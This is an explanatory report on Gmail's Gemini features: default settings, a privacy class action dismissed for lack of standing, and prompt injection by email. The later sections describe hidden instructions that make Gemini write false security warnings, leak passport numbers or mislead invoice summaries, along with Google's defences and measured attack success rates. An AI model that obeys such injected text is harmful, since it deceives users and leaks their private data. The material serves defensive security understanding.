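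Defaults don't always work this well. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large by psychology's usual standards, but several studies found no clear effect and two found the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users could easily see Gmail's settings as both, since Google presents the features as helpful and most users have never seen their inbox without smart features.

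It is hard to tell whether the default has a stronger or weaker effect in Gmail than in the 2002 experiment. The participants had the box in front of them, while a Gmail user has to know that a setting exists and find it two menus down, which should make the default stronger. But the participants chose only once, while a Gmail user who dislikes summaries sees another one every time she opens a long thread and may eventually look for the setting.

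Google could measure the default's effect fairly easily. Users in Europe and Japan must turn the settings on, while users elsewhere must turn them off. Comparing their choices would give only a rough answer, because attitudes to privacy differ between countries. For a better test, Google could ask a random half of new American users whether they want Gemini to read their mail, leave it on for the other half without asking, and compare how many in each group have it on a month later. If nearly everyone asked said yes, the default would look like a convenience, but if half said no, Google would be making the choice for many people.

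## The lawsuit over switching Gemini on by default

Thomas Thele, a Gmail user, sued Google for turning Gemini on by default. He filed a proposed class action in the federal court in San Jose, California, on November 11, 2025, two months before the January launch. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many others in the same position, and "proposed" means that no judge has yet approved the group. Thele wants to represent everyone in the United States with a Google account whose private communications Gemini tracked after Google turned on smart features for them.

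According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), Thele alleges that Gemini's smart features were opt-in until around October 10, 2025, when Google turned them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts. He says he never turned the setting on and that nobody told him about the change. Insurance Journal quotes his claim that Google uses Gemini to exploit "literally every email and attachment sent and received" in users' accounts.

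Thele also objects to the text beside the setting, which begins "When you turn this setting on, you agree". A user whose setting was already on never took the step that counts as agreement under Google's text. This objection would apply whether Google turned the setting on in October or years earlier.

### Did Google change anyone's settings?

On November 21, Google said publicly that it hadn't changed anyone's settings. It was responding to the viral claim about AI training, but its statement also contradicts Thele's account.

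BGR's writer found smart features still off in an account where they had long been disabled, which is evidence against the broadest version of the allegation, that Google switched them on for every account in October. Another of his accounts had smart features on for Gmail but off for Workspace. Neither account shows what happened to people who had never touched the setting, and ZDNet's new accounts show only how Google set up accounts in November. A dated screenshot from before October 10 or Google's own records would be better evidence.

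Google may have left users' settings unchanged but added Gemini to the features those settings allowed. If someone had accepted smart features years ago to use Smart Compose, the same setting would then have covered Gemini too. Google's statement would be literally true, and Thele could still say that he had never agreed to Gemini. This seems the most likely explanation, because the settings are older than Gemini and Google had recently reworded them, but no court has examined the evidence.

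### The laws Thele relies on

His main claim is under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against secret wiretapping and the recording of confidential communications. The law requires the consent of everyone involved, while the federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one party's consent.

Suppose Thele's doctor emails him about a test result. If leaving the default on counts as consent, Google has Thele's permission, which could satisfy a one-party rule. An all-party rule would also require the doctor's permission. The California law could therefore help people who write to Gmail users, although Thele's proposed class includes only people with Google accounts.

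It is less clear that the law covers what Gemini does. Legislators wrote it with telephone taps and hidden recorders in mind, whereas Gmail has to store an email to deliver it. The plaintiffs would have to explain why Gemini reading a stored message counts as eavesdropping or recording.

The other laws cited in the suit include the California Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and the federal Stored Communications Act, according to Wen, a lawyer at Covington, a firm that defends companies in such cases. The California law prohibits people from taking or using computer data without permission, and the federal law restricts access to stored messages. These claims also raise the question of whether a default setting can give Google permission.

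### Judge Wise's ruling

On January 21, 2026, less than two weeks after announcing the new Gmail features, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Clough (2026) reported in *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying* that Google argued the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any access to their data or any harm. This is an argument about standing, the requirement under Article III of the Constitution that a plaintiff in US federal court show a concrete injury before the case can go on.

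Judge Noel Wise agreed with Google on July 7. The complaint listed kinds of information Gemini "could have" learned from people's accounts, such as financial, medical and employment details, but didn't identify anything Gemini had accessed or used. "Most importantly, plaintiffs have not alleged that their own data has been impacted," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). By then the case had two named plaintiffs.

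Wise treated the complaint as one about Google's ability to read users' messages through Gemini. Having that ability doesn't show that Google ever read them.

The plaintiffs had also asked for an injunction, a court order governing what Google does in future. To get one, they had to show a "real or immediate threat" of further harm. Wise found no such threat, particularly because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature.

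MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) noted that Wise allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and Reuters reported that they had 21 days to do so. Law360's headline, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, describes the result more accurately than Reuters's "defeats". She didn't decide whether Google had changed the settings in October, whether a default can count as consent, or whether Gemini's use of mail was lawful.

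In *Mitchener v. CuriosityStream, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge had already dismissed a privacy suit over TikTok's tracking software because the plaintiff hadn't alleged an injury. She did not invent a stricter test for AI in the Gemini case.

### Could the plaintiffs have known more?

Gmail doesn't give users a log of the emails Gemini has read. If Gemini keeps nothing after a request, as Google says, there may be little for a user to find. Wise observed that the plaintiffs hadn't seen their data used in targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or other changes to their services. But Google says it doesn't use mail from Gmail's Gemini features for ads, so a user would see no such ads even if Gemini had read the mail.

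Google is likely to have better records of what Gemini read. Plaintiffs normally get a company's internal documents through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. But a case usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, so the plaintiffs may need to allege what Gemini read before they can see the records that show it.

This is a serious problem, but it doesn't fully excuse the original complaint. Plaintiffs don't have to prove their case at this stage. Judge Lucy Koh explained the usual test in an earlier case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013). A judge assumes the facts alleged are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible, which takes more than a "sheer possibility" of wrongdoing. Thele hadn't identified any particular email, chat or call.

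Users can also see some of Gemini's processing. A thread summary is good evidence that Gemini processed that thread, and since January many more people have received summaries without asking for them. A user who found one above a doctor's email could tell the court which message Gemini had processed and roughly when.

Even then, the judge might ask how the summary had hurt anyone. Gemini would have summarized an email for its recipient and, as far as that user could tell, shown it to nobody else. Many people would still consider this an intrusion if they hadn't agreed to it. Wise didn't have to decide whether it would count as a concrete injury in federal court, because the plaintiffs hadn't described any such event.

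The Supreme Court has held that standing requires a concrete injury even when a company has violated a statute. Vorys' *SCOTUS Remands Google Class-Action Settlement over Standing Issues* describes how the justices applied that rule to an earlier class action against Google, refusing to let a settlement stand until a lower court had examined whether the plaintiffs had been injured.

The rule is meant to limit federal courts to cases brought by people whom the defendant's conduct has actually affected. Without it, anyone with a Gmail account could sue over a setting that might break the law, even if Gemini had never processed their mail. But the rule also makes a practice that is hard to observe hard to challenge, even if it is unlawful.

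### The off switch as an answer

Wise's point about disabling the feature is relevant to the request for an injunction, but it wouldn't by itself defeat a claim for past harm, because turning Gemini off in July can't undo anything it did with a user's mail the previous October.

The reasoning is sensible for the two plaintiffs, who had little need of a court order because they knew about the setting and could change it in a few minutes. But to remove the risk by switching it off, they would have to give up other useful functions, such as automatic calendar entries for flights. The court doesn't weigh that loss in the passages of the ruling that Wen and Reuters quote.

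The reasoning also works badly for people who have never heard of the setting. They most need a court order, but anyone who knows enough to sue over the default also knows enough to turn it off. If other federal judges follow Wise, a company could protect many intrusive defaults from an injunction by providing an off switch, even one that few people find.

Wise's answer also wouldn't apply to a suit by someone like Thele's doctor, who can't turn off Gemini in Thele's account. That plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

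### Why claims over Gmail went ahead in 2013

The 2013 case combined seven lawsuits over Google's scanning of email to target ads and build profiles of users. Some plaintiffs had never used Gmail but had exchanged messages with people who did. On September 26, 2013, Koh let most of the claims proceed.

Inside Privacy's *Court Denies Google's Motion to Dismiss Gmail Wiretap Claims* explains that Google had relied on two exceptions in the federal Wiretap Act. The first covers interceptions in the ordinary course of an email provider's business. Google argued that ad scanning qualified because it helped pay for a free service, but Koh limited the exception to interceptions that help deliver a message or are incidental to delivering it. The second exception is consent, for which Google pointed to its terms, which said ads "may be" based on stored content. Koh found this inadequate because it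 told users only that Google was able to intercept their mail, not that it would.

The difference between what Google could do and what it actually did weakened Google's position in 2013, because a warning that it could scan mail didn't establish that users had agreed to scanning. The same difference helped Google in 2026, when an allegation that Gemini could read mail didn't establish that anyone had been harmed.

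The facts also differed. The 2013 plaintiffs could more easily show that the ad scanning had happened, because Google defended it as part of how Gmail worked. Thele's case stalled on whether he had alleged that his own mail had been accessed.

Standing was also easier to establish then. Koh accepted that invading a privacy right created by statute could itself be an injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *What's in Your Privacy Policy?* (2013). Mintz's *Alleged Wiretap Act and CIPA Violations Held to Satisfy Spokeo Test* (2016) describes a similar decision she made in 2016, after the Supreme Court had stressed the need for concrete harm. The plaintiff, Daniel Matera, said he had never had a Gmail account. The case ended in a settlement, which Mealey's *Google Email-Scanning Class Action Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2018) summarises as Google agreeing to stop scanning emails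 sent to Gmail users. That presumably meant scanning for ads, since Gmail still checks incoming mail for spam.

More recent decisions are less favourable to plaintiffs. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that routine website tracking hadn't caused a concrete injury. Another court cited *Popa* when it ruled that breaking California's privacy law isn't enough on its own to show a concrete injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026). That ruling partly depended on how little privacy people expect in the data involved. A private email is usually far more sensitive, so *Popa* doesn't rule out a well-supported claim about Gmail.

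In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello contrasts *Popa* with *Ambriz v. Google*, a February 2025 decision about AI tools that transcribed phone calls. The judge in *Ambriz* held that Google's ability to train its models on the calls was enough to state a claim, whether or not it had done so. Aiello expects the Ninth Circuit to have to choose between the two approaches. *Ambriz* would be of limited help to Thele, though, because the facts differ. The *Ambriz* plaintiffs alleged that Google's tools had transcribed their calls, and the dispute was about what Google could do with the data afterwards, whereas Thele hadn't identified any message that Gemini had processed.

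In June 2026 another federal judge in California let Chrome users pursue wiretap and privacy claims against Google over data collection, according to Mealey's (*Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). Google hadn't shown at that early stage that the users had consented.

### The amended complaint

The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in August, after their earlier one. *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (MLex, August 18, 2026) reports that they accuse Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan their emails, messages and video chats, and of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. Alleging that Gemini did scan their mail is stronger than alleging that it could, but the plaintiffs will probably need details, such as a summary of a particular thread. The court does not appear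 to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

If Wise again finds no standing, the plaintiffs might try a California state court, since Article III limits only federal courts. If she lets the case continue, they will face another obstacle. Thele's original complaint relied on Section 632 of the California law, which protects "confidential" communications. In 2013, Koh dismissed a claim under that section because the recipient of an email has a copy and can easily pass it on.

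Her decision doesn't bind Wise, and the argument is weaker for a video call that nobody records. But the plaintiffs may find it easier to show that Gemini read a particular email than to persuade a court that the email was confidential.

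## Can an incoming email mislead Gemini?

Strangers can influence what Gemini does with a user's mail. If they send an email containing an instruction, Gemini may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### How an email becomes an instruction

When a user asks for a summary, the model receives Google's instructions, the user's request and the email as text. It should follow the instructions and the request, and only describe the email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports that current models don't perfectly separate instructions from the material they are meant to work on. An email that addresses the model instead of the human reader can therefore change the summary.

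Gmail's older software was less exposed to manipulation by senders. A sender could try to raise an email's score in Priority Inbox but couldn't make the system write a sentence. Gemini follows instructions in ordinary language, which lets it handle requests that no programmer planned for but also makes prompt injection possible.

Attackers often hide the instruction. An email's underlying code can contain text that the mail program doesn't display, so the recipient sees an ordinary invoice, however carefully they read it, while the model may also receive the hidden text. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the model receives it depends on how the tool prepares the email.

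### The false security warning of July 2025

An unnamed researcher reported the best-known case in Gmail to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. Figueroa (2025) published the finding in *Phishing For Gemini* on July 10, 2025. Some news reports, such as Daily Security Review's *Google Gemini Email Summary Flaw Enables Hidden Phishing Attacks*, credit Figueroa with the discovery, but his post credits the researcher.

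In the demonstration, the recipient opened a harmless-looking email and pressed "Summarize this email". Gemini's summary included a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The warning looked as if it came from Google. In a real attack, a recipient who called the number would reach the attacker, who could then ask for the password.

0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but still needed the user to ask for a summary and act on it. Gmail now summarises some longer threads automatically, so if an attacker used a friend's hacked account to reply to an existing thread, the user might not have to ask for the summary. The user would usually still have to ask for a summary of a single email from a stranger. AI Inbox also runs without a request.

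Google referred reporters to its published defences and said some were still to come. According to Tom's Guide, it also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and blocked phishing links. Blocking links wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, which used a phone number.

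Google responded differently later that year, when the security company FireTail showed that Gemini could read another kind of invisible text in emails. Google told FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking people) and that a fix wouldn't make users less prone to such attacks, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google left the responsibility with users.

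This point has some merit, since a scammer can put the same lie in the visible email. But people may trust it more when it comes from their assistant. Researchers at the security company Permiso ran a similar test on Microsoft Copilot's summaries. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that one of them, Andi Ahmeti, said the most interesting result was how much more convincing the attacker's text became inside the assistant's own panel. That is a researcher's impression, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to treat a false summary as a flaw in the product.

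### Google's layers of defence

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several defences in addition to the filters that already block most spam and phishing. The last column of the table is an assessment of how much each could help against a false warning like the one in the 2025 demonstration.

| Defence | How it works | Against a false warning with a phone number |
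|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Gemini practises on attacks and learns to carry on with the user's request | Could prevent it |
| Screening content | Separate models look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out | Could prevent it |
| Reminders | Text added around the email tells Gemini to keep to the user's task | Could prevent it |
| Removing links | Gmail replaces a suspicious link with "suspicious link removed" | No help, because there is no link |
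| Asking the user | Gemini asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event | No help, because a summary takes no action |
| Notices | Gmail tells the user that it has blocked something | Helps only if another defence has worked |

So Google has to stop a misleading summary before or while Gemini writes it. The first three defences all depend on a model recognising an attack, and models can miss one.

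*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google keeps the defences up to date. Staff and automated programs test the products by attacking them, and outside researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws. Google reproduces each new attack, generates variants of it and retrains its screening models on them. It can change fixed rules, such as those for links, much faster than it can retrain a model. It also runs simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with and without each defence.

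Google hasn't published the success rates from those simulations, which would show how well Gmail itself is protected. Gavish writes only that Gemini has become significantly better at ignoring injected instructions, and that prompt injection isn't "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### What Google measured

Shi and colleagues give figures for the model alone, not for Gmail. They invented conversations in which a user had mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise their latest email, which contained an attack. The attack succeeded only if Gemini used its email tool to send the passport number to the attacker's address. A second version of the test used calendar events.

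Three automated programs wrote the attacks, tried them on the model and revised them. Two produced ordinary language and the third produced random-looking text. The table shows how often each program's best attack obtained a passport number from Gemini 2.0 without defences and from Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

| Scenario | Type of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
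|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Ordinary language, first program | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Ordinary language, second program | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Ordinary language, first program | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Ordinary language, second program | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. (Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of approximately 47%, but it is 47 percentage points. The relative reduction is about 53%.)

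The training helped a great deal against random-looking text but much less against ordinary language. The calendar results are a fairer test of how well the training works in a new situation, because Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool. In the calendar tests, the strongest attack still worked almost every time.

Testing Gemini 2.5 only with older attacks would have understated its vulnerability. When the researchers reused attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Attacks revised against Gemini 2.5 showed how vulnerable it still was. Real attackers can also revise their attacks, and developing a highly successful one against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

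Combining defences worked far better than training alone. The researchers added a warning telling the model not to reveal private information after reading outside material. With it, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop Gemini from doing something the user wants, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. And because it addresses leaks, it might not prevent a summary from stating a false deadline.

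Even 6.2% would be high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. At that rate, if 10,000 people's assistants read the same malicious email, about 620 would leak something. Gmail's rate should be lower because it has further defences, and the models have changed since. But Google's published figures don't show how much lower, and they don't cover misleading summaries.

### What remains unsolved

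Shi and colleagues don't expect training to make a model immune, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance. They also found that more capable models aren't automatically safer. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. So the move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 and later models doesn't by itself show that Gmail became harder to mislead.

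Their tests were also fairly simple. Each attack tried to trigger one extra action, and most of the testing used text. An attack with several steps might get past defences that did well in these tests.

The researchers propose treating the model as a part that may fail and building safeguards around it. One option is to limit what the model can do after reading a stranger's email, so that even a successful prompt injection has little effect.

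### Attacks reported in 2026

No public report from 2026 appears to show an attack on Gmail's thread summaries, inbox answers or AI Inbox, either in a test or against real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who find a flaw often report it privately and publish months later, if at all.

Attackers have started trying the technique on email assistants in general. On October 7 the security company Barracuda described a real phishing email that targeted both the recipient and an AI assistant. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, while hidden instructions could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). In another of its examples, hidden text in an invoice email told an assistant to falsely list changing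 a supplier's payment details as a priority action.

That second attack targets the kind of list AI Inbox produces. A user who would distrust a stranger's request for new bank details might accept "Update the supplier's payment details" as a task Gmail had found for them. Barracuda's example doesn't show that Gmail would list such a task.

On October 22, Sublime Security saw a campaign that hid instructions for email assistants in fake invoices of around $88,000. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the senders posed as founders or chief executives and mostly wrote to financial controllers. These cases show that criminals now attempt prompt injection by email, but not that an assistant was fooled or that anyone lost money because of it.

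Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint of a purpose-built summariser that used a small Claude model. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and none mentioned the correct figures. The 100% failure rate can't be applied to Gmail, because the test used a single email and a system with no safeguards. But the test shows that a manipulated summary can look completely normal. A reader who might be suspicious of a sudden password warning probably wouldn't question a wrong amount on an expected invoice.

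In both cases the reader can catch the deception by opening the email, because the false statement won't be in the visible text. This is worth doing before paying money or calling a number.

### When the assistant can act

An assistant that can read private files and send information out can do harm without misleading the reader, whereas a misleading summary does harm only if the reader believes it and acts on it.

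Noma Security found such a flaw in June 2025 in Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product that searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. A specially written email, invitation or document could expose company data without the employee clicking on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google has fixed the flaw. Other researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the day's events, the instructions could make it leak emails or control home devices. Google says it has fixed that flaw too, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. Both were demonstrations by researchers, and neither involved the features Google launched in Gmail in January 2026.

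Gmail's features differ in how much an attacker could gain from them:

- A thread summary uses one conversation and appears only to the user, so the main danger is deception.
- An inbox answer can draw on the whole mailbox, but it also goes only to the user. Google says Gemini won't display images from outside addresses, which closes one route by which an answer could pass data to an attacker.
- A draft reply can contain details from other emails and goes to another person, who may be the attacker.

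Drafts are therefore the most obvious way for an injected instruction to get private information out of Gmail today. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack with Suggested Replies or Help Me Write, and the user would still have to press Send.

### How much confirmation helps

Suppose 2% of malicious emails get past Google's defences and produce a harmful draft, and users send 10% of those drafts without noticing. (Both rates are invented.) The attack then succeeds in

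0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 2 cases in 1,000. If Gmail sent the drafts automatically, it would succeed in 20. Confirmation would prevent nine-tenths of the harm in this example, but only because users reject nine out of ten bad drafts. If the false information that misled Gemini also misleads the user, they may approve far more of them.

Users can also approve an action without realizing it. The security company SafeBreach demonstrated this with Gemini on Android, using message notifications rather than email (Fadilpašić, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, 2026). The user saw or heard a harmless question and said yes, and Gemini could treat the answer as permission for a different action. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving its content screening, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026).

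A confirmation step protects users best when it shows the whole action, including the recipient's address and the full text of the email. It protects them less in a spoken conversation, when they may not be looking at the screen, or once they are so used to correct drafts that they tap without reading. The unreleased version of AI Inbox that would carry out tasks seems to include a review before anything is sent. Barnes's longer-term plan to let Gmail answer certain kinds of email automatically would remove that check for those emails, leaving only Google's other defences to stop an attack.
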